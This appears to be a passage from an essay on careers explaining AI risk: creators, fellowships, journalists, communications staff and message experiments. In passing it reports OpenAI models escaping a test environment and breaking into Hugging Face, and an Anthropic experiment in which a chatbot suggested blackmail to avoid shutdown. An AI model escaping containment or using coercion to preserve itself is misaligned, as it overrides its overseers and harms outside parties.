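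Talks and local groups mostly attract people who are already interested, as the worried audience at the Harvard talk illustrates. A group's organiser needs to be good at bringing people together, and can do the work part-time. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Kuhan, a Stanford student who founded a group after noticing that no campus organisation worked on existential risk. The group now runs courses and conferences. Such groups can easily collapse when the founder graduates or changes jobs.

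Academics who appear in the media need to answer complicated questions briefly. They may also drift outside their expertise, since a presenter might ask a computer scientist about geopolitics. Audiences are especially likely to misunderstand probabilities. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), points out that inside an AI lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane or a drug.

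A book takes the most time, and the subject may change before the author finishes. A book that needs 1,000 hours of work takes almost four years at five hours a week. Someone who began at that pace when OpenAI released ChatGPT would have finished in the autumn of 2026, and the early chapters would have described systems that few people still used.

### How people first hear about these ideas

A conversation with a friend hardly matters if most people enter the field through famous books and large websites. The large surveys that come closest to showing how people enter are of the effective altruism (EA) community, which overlaps with the AI risk field but also includes people who work on global poverty or animal welfare.

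In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 1,912 people said where they had first heard of effective altruism. The most common answers were a personal contact (16%) and 80,000 Hours (13%). In *EA Survey 2022*, which had about 3,500 respondents, 22.6% named a personal contact, 13.5% named 80,000 Hours, and 13.1% named a book, article or blog post. Local and university groups were also a more common source than in earlier years. Personal contact was a more common answer among women and people who described their gender in another way (30.2%) than among men (18.4%), so a field that relied on blogs alone would probably attract a narrower set of people.

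These percentages are easy to overinterpret. Suppose the community doubles in size, and existing members introduced the 22.6% of newcomers who first heard about it from someone they knew. Each existing member then introduced 0.226 newcomers on average, or about one for every four or five members. That is a reasonable result for ordinary conversation, but far less than if each recruit brought in several more.

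The surveys also leave out everyone who heard about the ideas from a friend and did nothing, so they can't measure how often a conversation leads someone to act. And they don't show how many people would soon have heard about the ideas from somebody else.

### How a main job helps and gets in the way

A job can supply what a full-time communicator spends years trying to get, such as the platform, influential connections and credibility that 80,000 Hours lists. It thinks that great success in almost any slightly public role puts someone in a good position to spread ideas, and says that if the singer Ariana Grande asked for advice, it would not tell her to quit music for AI safety research. It advised Marcus Daniell, an Olympic tennis player who founded High Impact Athletes in 2020. The organization encourages professional athletes to pledge part of their prize money to charities. Daniell could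 approach other players as a colleague, which a charity's marketing department could not do.

In AI, the clearest example is Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. In 2019 he published *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers about keeping control of AI, and in 2021 he gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on AI. An unknown writer with the same arguments would have found it much harder to reach either audience, and critics can't easily say that Russell doesn't understand the technology.

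A salary also gives a communicator some independence. 80,000 Hours warns that people in competitive areas such as film can spend much of their careers making whatever sells. Someone with a day job can write about incident reporting for 200 readers because they don't need the writing to pay their rent.

But the job may come with rules about what an employee can reveal or say. Scott Alexander started his blog *Slate Star Codex* in 2013, while he was training as a psychiatrist, and it became influential enough for the EA surveys to track it as a separate source. In June 2020 he took it offline because a *New York Times* reporter planned to print his surname. He feared this would interfere with treating patients and that he could lose his job. He left the clinic, set up his own practice, and began publishing again on Substack in January 2021. Few part-time bloggers could change their work like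 this. 80,000 Hours also warns that one unintentionally offensive post can damage a career for years, even if readers misunderstood it.

People who work at AI companies have the hardest time avoiding conflicts of interest. They know the most about the systems, but many own shares that would lose value if a warning succeeded. Sceptics may also suspect them of advertising how powerful their product is.

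### The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a short joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Shortly before, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The statement had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web (*1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The blogger Willison later counted 1,324.

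The signatories warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they wanted only the option of a pause.

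The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that evening in *Pacing the Frontier*. Of the 1,134 people on it, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Many were senior, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

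Seventy of them left comments, which show how much they disagreed. David Clyde, who works on training at OpenAI, was afraid of every path he could see that lacked a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely. So it would be wrong to cite the letter as evidence that over a thousand insiders expect catastrophe.

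Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter had given up too much for this breadth. In comments that thezvi quotes, he objected to the opening line, which calls a dramatically better future possible but not guaranteed. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and a joint statement about better commutes would look bad. thezvi agreed that the letter was softer than the situation deserved, but thought stronger wording would have lost signatures. Both may be right. Soares judged the letter as an explanation of the risk, which it does poorly, but many signatories had a different purpose for it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Employees could already suspect that colleagues at rival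 companies were worried, but the letter let them see the names and know that everyone else had seen them too.

Anthropic and OpenAI responded favourably, though nothing they said obliged them to change their plans. Anthropic said it supported the petition and that its own research pointed to the same need. OpenAI said that the world would need to pace AI if development accelerated enough, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development.

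Staff described competition as the main constraint on their employers. Jon Wolverton, a Google engineer, wrote that it seemed to push all the labs to minimise their work on catastrophic risks. Stephanie Chan, also at Google, added that antitrust rules hamper coordination between companies. Chan said she was signing in a personal capacity, and a Meta employee noted that he did not speak for the company. Another 267 signatories, nearly a quarter of the total, withheld their names.

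Signing took a few minutes and no talent for writing. The signatures mattered because of where the signatories worked, so anyone who had already resigned in protest would have had less to offer this particular effort. (A resignation can reach a much larger audience, as Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic did that September.)

### What AI companies let their staff say

Even a small letter had been difficult two years earlier, in June 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked for a "right to warn" the public about risks. The Hill reports that six stayed anonymous and that the group blamed broad confidentiality agreements for silencing them. All the current OpenAI employees among them withheld their names, according to TechRepublic's *Some Generative AI Company Employees Pen Letter Wanting ‘Right to Warn’*. Shortly before the letter, reports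 had emerged that people who left OpenAI could allegedly lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and promised to change it.

By that measure, 867 named signatories in 2026 is a remarkable change. But the comparison makes the companies look better than it should, because the 2024 group criticised its employers, while the 2026 group made a request to the government with a chief executive's support. In a later post, thezvi writes that current staff still face cultural pressure against discussing existential risk in public and sometimes lack permission, especially at Anthropic. He takes this as proof that the warnings aren't marketing. It is decent evidence about the staff but weaker evidence about the executives, who could welcome vague talk of powerful AI and still dislike specific complaints.

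Some contracts limit what employees can say. *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, in IBTimes UK, reports that Google DeepMind researchers in Britain found a clause barring them from criticising the company for life. Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, two researchers who had resigned over Google's military work, made it public on 21 October 2026. On 30 October an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Days later the company said that new contracts no longer restricted criticism after employment, but existing contracts did not change. British law voids such terms where they would block a protected disclosure, for example about a crime or a danger to health and safety. A general opinion that AI is developing too fast might not qualify, and employees who aren't sure whether they are protected may well keep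 quiet.

OpenAI's staff seemed freer to speak. In September 2026, the OpenAI researcher Mikita Balesni posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and his colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he could say so. *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, in The Standard, quotes both posts and reports that the two men were dismissed about three weeks later, along with Jasmine Wang.

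OpenAI said that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, and that the decision had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers feared that their dismissal would discourage others from speaking, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Wang, Liguori and Kirsch had also signed the July letter, but nothing public connects their signatures with their departures.

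Both accounts of the OpenAI case centre on contact with outside safety organisations. This suggests that posting an opinion is less risky for an employee than passing on information, though the two are hard to tell apart in advance. Korbak says OpenAI told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside group investigating the Hugging Face attack, and that talking to METR was his job.

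## What full-time roles exist, and how do people enter them?

Most people who explain AI risk full time are independent creators, journalists or in-house communications staff. The three jobs require many of the same skills, but people enter them and get paid in different ways.

### Robert Miles's career as a creator

Robert Miles was one of the first people to make a living by explaining AI risk. As a computer science undergraduate, he concluded that AI with general, human-like abilities would probably arrive in his lifetime and would not go well by default. He began a PhD because he assumed that working on the problem meant becoming a researcher. He also started appearing on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing, where his videos on AI safety did well. Shapira's *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator* introduces him as having dropped out in 2011 to focus on communication, but Miles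 says in the interview that the idea of doing it for a living came to him very gradually.

When Miles started his own channel, he mentioned it on Computerphile, and about a thousand people subscribed before his videos had a thousand views in total. He says this made starting the channel no risk at all. Most beginners can't reach an audience like Computerphile's, so his career is better evidence of what a good explainer can do with an audience than of how long it takes to find one.

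Miles attributes his skill mostly to practice. He spent a lot of time on Reddit answering strangers' questions about science and computing, and he learned where people got bored or lost and what they were likely to ask next. He also writes and edits his videos carefully. He told Shapira he is much less coherent when he has to improvise.

In Greenberg's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021), Miles said that his income came from grants and from viewers who paid him through the membership site Patreon, not from YouTube. The Long-Term Future Fund (2020), which supports individuals and small projects, gave him $60,000 and called him the first skilled person in the field to work full time on video. He first applied for grants in about 2018 and received around $40,000 for a year. In 2025, after asking an AI tool to look up his grants, he said they totaled only about $300,000, or a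 little over $40,000 a year. Patreon added to this, but it is still a modest sum for the person Shapira calls the most popular AI safety educator on YouTube.

Miles didn't depend on advertising, so he could work slowly. He wanted each video to be the best on its subject, because otherwise he could recommend somebody else's. He often abandoned videos halfway through and uploaded irregularly, although YouTube rewards frequent uploads.

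Oliver Habryka, who wrote up the grant for the fund, was glad that Miles presented alignment as a technical problem, kept it out of party politics and tried to interest future researchers instead of reaching as many people as possible. Average views on Miles's videos had risen from roughly 20,000 to over 100,000 since an earlier grant. Habryka wrote that it would not surprise him if more than 15% of the people who discovered AI alignment in the previous year had done so through Miles's channel. This was a guess, and he said he was very uncertain how much engagement the views represented.

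Miles had a similar doubt. He told Greenberg that many viewers enjoyed the videos and would have liked to do more, but no opportunity came up. He therefore built a community on Discord, a chat service, and had its members answer viewers' questions. A bot called Stampy collected questions from the comments under his videos. Members discussed each question and drafted an answer, and the bot posted it on YouTube once enough other members had endorsed it. Endorsements counted for more from people whose own answers had done well. The group had only about a hundred members at that point, all of them paying supporters, but some had already started projects together. In terms of the recruitment theory, Miles was trying to supply the step between watching a video and doing something about it.

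He also helped MIRI and two university research centres communicate their work, according to his biography in Byford and Miles's *AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles* (2021). He read a weekly newsletter on alignment research aloud as a podcast, and he narrates another popular YouTube channel, Rational Animations. His subject has recently shifted. He told Shapira that technical questions still interest him most, but that what people do about AI now matters more, so he plans more videos answering mistaken claims he keeps hearing. MIRI also turned away from technical work, although Miles thinks the problem is more tractable than MIRI does.

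Other creators do much more to attract clicks. Drew Spartz, whose channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped at first. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), he then found a detail deep in Anthropic's paper that let him replace "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video got 10 million views. Creators read research papers for this kind of material, then script, film, edit and answer comments, but a title can matter more to a video's audience than weeks of work on its content. Spartz has since moved from industry news towards stories about how a superhuman AI might take over.

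Besides income from advertising, viewers and grants, creators can get paid by advocacy organisations to cover AI risk, largely because these organisations struggle to gather an audience themselves. All the videos on the British non-profit ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while one video it paid another channel to make got 1.6 million.

### Three programmes for creators

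Miles needed years of practice, a lucky introduction and patient funders. Since 2025, three programmes have tried to supply some of this on purpose.

| | Frame Fellowship | Plz Don't Kill Us | Digital Media Accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 8 weeks from January 2026, then 10 weeks from September | July 2026 | Open since 2025 |
| Size | 11 people, then 14 | Nearly 60 people | 30 projects by April 2026 |
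| Support | Mentors, studio, money | Free room, visiting mentors | Money |
| Main obligation | 60% of posts on AI and society (first group) | One video a day, on any subject | Tell the audience who paid |
| Intended result | Skilled communicators on AI | Popular creators who may take up AI | More about AI on channels people already follow |

A recent graduate of the University of California, Los Angeles, cofounded Frame with Austin Chen to find "the next Rob Miles". The graduate had read *AI 2027*, turned down a consulting job and moved to the Bay Area, then run some campaigns with creators and decided that the field had too few people who could talk to outsiders. Frame accepted 11 of more than 150 applicants for its first group.

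The Philadelphia Inquirer found that most of these fellows were new to the vocabulary of AI safety. They included former climate activists and someone who had been making videos about books. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, mainly covers AI as it relates to work. About 70% of her audience are women, and many viewers are in East Africa or the African diaspora. She told the newspaper that they might not otherwise hear from this part of the AI world. Her posts could satisfy the 60% rule without mentioning extinction, because the rule covered any effect of AI on society.

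Established creators, including Miles and Spartz, mentored the fellows. The organisers held most of these sessions in the first week and left the rest of the time for making videos, with a meeting every two weeks to find out what was holding people up. Fellows still complained that eight weeks was too short, so the second group got ten.

That second group was an experienced one. The organisers chose 14 people from what they say were hundreds of applications, so the odds were no better than before. The 14 include a former CNBC correspondent, a producer who has worked for the BBC and CNN, an advertising director with two awards from Cannes, and the founder of a media company with over a million subscribers. The selection criteria included how much a person would benefit from taking part, but someone with no track record would probably have found it very hard to get in.

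Plz Don't Kill Us was more open to people without experience, and many of its fellows had never done this kind of work before. Almost all the admissions decisions were made by the writer Aella and by Ronny Fernandez, who works at Lighthaven, the Berkeley venue that hosted it. Their application form asked the usual questions about AI and video, as well as an obscene question about a cow. Transformer reports that one organiser wanted people who would find the group shocking to filter themselves out, while Fernandez wanted to make it clear that the camp had no human resources department. It did have a conduct policy, which he declined to share. The question was an odd filter for a project that hoped to reach people outside its own circle, since it favoured those who already shared the founders' sense of humour. Nearly every fellow the reporter asked had applied because of Aella. Still, the fellows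 included an opera singer, a former journalist and Avalon Warren, who had over 1.3 million followers for her videos about hair, make-up and fashion.

The camp had little formal teaching, though well-known guests visited. Its main discipline was a rule that anyone who hadn't posted by 11:59 pm had to leave. The organisers hoped that some fellows would become famous and stay friendly, giving them a network of celebrities to call on in an emergency. Tyler Alterman, a fellow who had spent years as a professional effective altruist, doubted that this could work. Asked what would happen if a star like Ariana Grande took up AI safety, he thought it would be jarring and would alienate many of her fans. If he is right, the organisers' famous friends may have the least influence just when they are called on.

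The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* funds creators but doesn't train them. It prefers people who already have a following and will keep covering AI in their regular output. Its suggested projects include a TikTok account with daily AI news, a newsletter explaining research papers, and a short series about AI and jobs on an education channel. By September 2026 it was prioritizing three topics: the race to replace human workers, incidents and growing harms from advanced AI, and the ways people might lose control of it. It therefore has much more say over what creators cover than the camp had, though they must disclose the support.

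The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on the accelerator. If it spent that for a year on 30 projects, each would receive $40,000 on average, about what Miles received in 2018. The grants may vary a lot, because a newsletter costs much less to produce than a series of films.

The accelerator's theory of change has the fewest uncertain steps. The creator already has an audience and agrees to make something about AI, so the only question is whether people who came for physics or cookery will watch it. Frame also has to make its fellows better at the job. Plz Don't Kill Us needs an unknown person to become popular, stay interested in AI, decide to talk about it and keep the audience's trust afterwards. But its possible reward is larger, because a creator who is sincerely convinced doesn't have to be paid for each video.

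The two residential programmes also disagree with Miles about how fast to work. Frame's founder concluded from the first group that creators should concentrate on inputs, such as making more videos and testing more ideas, and let the results follow. Miles would rather abandon a video than publish a mediocre one. But he practised explaining things on Reddit, where a poor explanation disappeared quickly and did him no harm. Perhaps creators need the daily deadline only until they are established, and then need the freedom to ignore it.

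### What happened after the programmes

Frame's organisers say that the first group of fellows produced over 260 pieces of content in eight weeks, and that these received an estimated 7 million views. The average is about 27,000 views per piece, though a few popular pieces probably account for much of the total. The organisers also say that 60% of the fellows, which must mean six or seven people, received funding, contracts or partnerships afterwards.

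One fellow, Mateus De Sousa, went from 1,500 followers to more than 5,000, and his average views per video rose from 20,000 to 200,000. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, hired him for content strategy, and the Future of Life Institute paid for another year of full-time work. Veronica Hylak made more than ten videos and won a contract with the Center for AI Safety. Another fellow, Michael Trazzi, organised a protest of over 200 people outside the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

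These figures come from people who were recruiting a second group and raising money for it, and there is no comparison with similar creators who didn't take part. Frame picked people who looked likely to grow, so some of them would have grown anyway. The funding is also not a fully independent sign of success, because it came from the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, Seismic and other organisations in the same field. It shows that fellows could satisfy the people who pay for messages about AI risk, but not yet that they could earn a living from an audience. Creators who rely on this funding depend on a handful of funders staying interested.

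The second group finishes on 15 November 2026, so its results are not yet known. Its design suggests that Frame is now less committed to the model of a creator working alone. Six of the 14 members are working with organisations, including the Center for AI Safety, the research training programme MATS and The Midas Project, which investigates AI companies. Their work is closer to in-house communications than to what Miles did.

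Most fellows at Plz Don't Kill Us, like most people who post short videos, didn't go viral. The most popular video on the camp's feed was about a woman running towards her best friend and had nothing to do with AI. The most successful video about AI was a TikTok by Avisha NessAiver, an experienced science communicator, which got over 6 million views. It debunked false claims about how much water data centres use. That was useful to the public, but it eased one worry about AI and didn't discuss catastrophe, so its views hardly count as progress on AI risk.

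Warren came closer to what the organisers had in mind. By the end of July she was posting about the break-in at Hugging Face to people who had followed her for fashion. One organiser, keltan, who also works for MIRI, hoped that the camp would get more views per dollar than ordinary advertising, but the organisers had not yet done a full review when Transformer published its report. It will take longer to find out whether any of the participants keep talking about AI once they no longer have a deadline and friends around them who care about it.

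It is also unclear how freely the fellows reached their views. Fernandez said he would encourage anyone who wanted to argue against taking existential risk seriously, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the camp's videos and saw none that made that case. The fellows may have been persuaded that the risk is serious, or they may have wanted to please hosts they admired, which Fernandez worried about.

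### Journalists

Reporters who cover AI spend much of their time getting information from people who are reluctant to share it. They read court filings and safety reports, talk to current and former employees of AI companies, ask the companies for a response, and defend every important sentence to an editor and sometimes a lawyer. Their employers include newspapers, broadcasters, magazines and specialist publications such as Transformer.

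Journalists can enter this work through the Tarbell Fellowship, a 12-month programme for early- and mid-career journalists that includes a funded nine-month placement at a major newsroom (Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*). The current fellowship runs from June 2026 to the end of May 2027. Fellows first take a ten-week course on AI and the basics of journalism and attend a week-long summit in the Bay Area. They then work as AI reporters at their host newsroom. Recent hosts include Bloomberg, *The Guardian*, *Time*, NBC News and *MIT Technology Review*.

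*Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants* (Roush, 2026) lists stipends of $60,000 to $80,000 for people early in their careers and $90,000 to $110,000 for senior fellows, who have at least five years' experience in journalism or AI. A stipend is more predictable than a creator's income, and even the lowest one matches the grant Miles received in 2020, when he was already well known.

Media Rights Agenda's *Tarbell Fellowship Opens 2026 Applications for Aspiring AI Journalists* says that newsroom experience helps but is not strictly required, and that people can apply from anywhere, though some placements require permission to work in the United States or Britain. The centre says that experience in AI governance or technical research is also an advantage. A policy researcher who writes clearly could therefore get in.

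If a newsroom would have hired someone to cover AI anyway, the fellowship changes who pays and perhaps who gets the job, but readers get about as many stories as before. The fellowship makes more difference at a newsroom that could not otherwise afford the post, or where a fellow does slow investigative work that a busy AI desk would have skipped. Its impact also depends on what fellows do after the nine months end. The 2025 fellowship could last up to 24 months with extensions, and a fellow who is still covering AI five years later will have produced far more than during the placement alone.

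Tarbell prefers old and prestigious outlets to social media. In a personal account of working there, one employee argues that careful reporting gives a society its shared facts. People who dislike a newspaper's politics still tend to believe its report of an earthquake, and they can then argue about what to do. The employee accepts that many people now get their news from videos and podcasts, and thinks somebody other than Tarbell should reach them there. This division of labour seems sensible, because a creator who makes a video about an AI incident often relies on a reporter to establish what happened.

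A campaigner starts with something they think people should believe or do and looks for truthful, persuasive ways to convince them, while a journalist has to publish what they find, even if it leaves readers less worried about AI.

Tarbell's recruitment shows some tension between these aims. In its call for 2025 fellows, Tarbell said that people interested in reducing risks from advanced AI neglect journalism as a career, and partly for that reason invited them to join. It left this out of its call for 2026 fellows, where it said that journalists can lead public debate, draw attention to policy proposals and hold AI companies to account, and asked for people who want a career in journalism and think deeply about what AI could do. The Tarbell employee writes that the centre is not an advocacy organisation, that it often funds reporting its staff disagree with, and that people who find neutrality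 frustrating should work elsewhere.

Transformer's report on Plz Don't Kill Us shows what this means in practice. Tarbell publishes Transformer, and both the fellowship and the camp want the public to understand AI better. But the report raises the question of how the camp enforced its conduct policy, quotes a mentor who suspected the camp could reach only people who already agreed with its founders, and describes fellows who shrugged when asked whether they were manufacturing a grassroots movement. A press officer for the camp would have left most of this out, which would not necessarily have been dishonest.

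The Philadelphia Inquirer's article about creators does something similar. It quotes people who fear extinction, but it also states that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims that the whole species is in imminent danger. It also includes the view of Merve Hickok of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, who thinks that money on both sides has polarised the field and distracted policymakers from civil rights. The creators interviewed had no control over what else the article included.

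Reporters still influence opinion through their choice of subject, and Tarbell's theory of change relies on this. With more people covering AI, someone is more likely to notice a broken promise or read the appendix of a safety report. The usual measures of success are accuracy, exclusive stories, and follow-up by other reporters or officials. Readers' level of concern about AI is an unsuitable measure because a journalist who used it would have a reason to drop reassuring stories.

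A standard of this kind also limits what headlines can claim. Spartz could put "murder" in the title of a video about an experiment in which nobody died. A newspaper editor might also have accepted the word, but would probably have wanted "simulated" near it.

### In-house communications

Organisations that work on AI risk employ people to explain that work, and at a small one the same person may write the newsletter and speak to reporters. In a career profile, the career advice organisation Probably Good divides communications into public relations, marketing, outreach to donors and decision makers, internal communications, and work on behalf of one influential person, such as preparing a director for an interview. It advises people who want to do well in the field to learn several of these, especially if their employer is small.

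One recent advertisement on *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* is for a full-time communications specialist in AI safety and policy. The specialist will plan content for several platforms, run social media, respond quickly to news, help with video scripts and build relationships with reporters. The job supports investigations and advocacy, and can be done from home. The board's summary, which is labeled as AI-written, doesn't include a salary.

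Much of the work is translating between groups. Researchers use shorthand that outsiders don't understand. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the research non-profit Palisade Research after leaving Anthropic, told the first Frame fellows that the public doesn't talk about "mesa-optimizers", which are AI systems that develop goals of their own during training. A press officer might write instead that the AI could learn to want something its developers never intended. This is easier to follow, but "want" may make readers imagine a mind with feelings, so somebody has to decide whether the clearer wording is worth that risk and then check the sentence with the researcher.

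Ladish worked out his own version by talking to strangers in bars, airports and taxis. He found that people were usually interested if he told them directly that he thought everyone might die. Talking to strangers this way is useful practice for a press officer too, although someone reading a press release can't ask the writer to explain it.

A communications worker in the effective altruism movement lists two further requirements. Staff need to feel responsible for the ideas they present, which are usually other people's, and should check every number before they post it. They should also be happy in a supporting role, because editing, ghostwriting, filming and coordination rarely bring public credit. Somebody who mainly wants to be heard may be much happier as a creator.

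Press work depends heavily on timing. When OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a press officer at a safety organisation would have had perhaps a few hours to learn what had happened, agree a statement with someone who understood the technical details, and reach reporters before they finished their stories. A fast but wrong statement can damage the organisation long after the story has passed. This is one reason to build relationships with reporters beforehand, so that they will wait twenty minutes for an accurate answer.

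Campaigns take longer and involve many more people. In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety announced three at once. It supported Team Human, a campaign in which creators published videos and asked followers to sign a call for a global slowdown in AI through international agreements. It ran a songwriting contest with an organisation in Oakland, offering $25,000 in prizes. It also helped to host a retreat in Los Angeles for actors, creators, philanthropists and media executives. Staff had to agree on wording, recruit the creators, coordinate their videos, find judges, and arrange to deliver the signatures to legislators. Because Team Human calls for a slowdown, staff now also have to defend a specific demand, which the center's 2023 statement on extinction avoided making.

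Some of the announcement's impressive claims are hard to interpret. The Team Human creators have more than 300 million subscribers between them, but someone who follows five of the channels is counted five times, and most subscribers don't watch every video. One of the contest's organisers said that people who had never read an AI safety report heard the songs and understood exactly what was at stake. Perhaps they did, but they would have applauded about as much if they had just liked the music. Of the three winning songs, only the third-placed one was plainly about humans losing control of AI. The first-placed song was about what people lose when machines make art.

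Probably Good says that communications jobs generally require an undergraduate degree in journalism, marketing, English or another subject that involves a lot of writing, and that employers often ask for samples of work. These can come from a blog, a student newspaper, or independent work in video or events. For a job tied to one cause, it suggests learning the subject first and developing communication skills alongside it. This fits MIRI's experience of struggling to find writers who were good enough at both.

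Some people arrive from the other two roles, as De Sousa did when Seismic hired him. An investigative journalist in the second Frame group is now making videos with The Midas Project. The opposite move may be harder. An editor could reasonably hesitate to let someone report on AI companies after a few years of campaigning against them, so someone equally drawn to journalism and advocacy might do well to try journalism first.

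In-house staff find it hardest to show that their work made a difference, because they amplify other people's work. Probably Good says the counterfactual value of communications is hard to measure and recommends proxies, such as an organisation's share of news coverage on its subject or the proportion of the public who understand its mission. It also warns that organisations have incentives to mislead donors and customers, and advises staff to be open about failures, which is harder for someone whose job is to make the employer look good.

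A message's effect is easier to measure, at least over a few minutes. Staff can write two versions, show each to a randomly chosen half of a sample, and ask everyone the same questions afterwards. They can also start by asking what people already care about, as Seismic did. It found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among the AI concerns it asked about, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. An organisation that exists to prevent extinction then has to decide whether to open its message with extinction or with jobs.

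## What do experiments show about messages on AI risk?

An organisation that can't decide whether to open with extinction or with jobs can test both messages. Several research groups have run such tests on AI risk, but the tests are still few and each leaves out something important.

The most informative tests randomly choose who sees a message, so a large difference in people's answers afterwards is probably due to the message. The study with the most encouraging result for people who give talks about AI risk did not randomize.

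### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes. One of his objections was that language models might be easier to align than older kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing and so may interpret human values better. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

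About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, for the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. With each answer counted as the midpoint of its range, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but it could only jump from one range to the next, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

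| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Same answer | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

(The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.) Newcomers moved most, with 60% giving a higher answer after the talk, while none of the self-described experts did. This makes sense, because people who already know the arguments have presumably taken them into account. But there were only 15 newcomers and ten experts, and Kestin and Soares call the evidence of a downward trend among experts weak. They also asked about familiarity only after the talk, so people who found the arguments new and striking may have rated their earlier knowledge lower.

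Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares think this shows that people really revised their beliefs. It could also mean that an hour with a persuasive speaker makes people too confident about a probability on which experts disagree widely.

We can't tell how much of the rise the arguments caused, because there was no control group. Everyone who answered the second survey had just spent an hour with Soares, and some may have given the answer they thought he hoped for. Anonymous polling reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. People may also have felt they were expected to change their answer when surveyed again. The organisers could easily have avoided this problem by asking a random half of the audience before the talk and the other half after it.

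The audience was also unusual. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, and 93% already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier polls. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, and they would include anyone who left early because the talk annoyed them.

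Soares is MIRI's president and cowrote the book, so he has an interest in showing that the talk worked. The paper discusses social pressure and the self-selected audience, but doesn't list this interest among its limitations. There was no follow-up survey, so the rise could have faded within days. For someone planning a talk, the result is mildly encouraging about curious newcomers but provides very little evidence about people who wouldn't have come.

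### Articles about severe risks

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as writing that it might "want" something, changes readers' opinions. The 815 participants, all adults in the United States with no background in computer science, answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of extracts from published articles.

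Readers were randomly assigned a text about language models or recommendation systems, written with or without human terms for the systems. For example, one version of an article said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions, at least over a single session.

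A fifth group of 97 people read about severe risks instead. Their extracts came from the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic AI risks, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on the experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail. Hou and colleagues included this group mainly to check whether one reading session could change people's views, and it did change some of them.

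| Opinion, on a five-point scale | Severe-risk readers, before and after | Change | Change in the other four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | 2.25 → 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Testing can make AI safe | 2.17 → 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | 3.21 → 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

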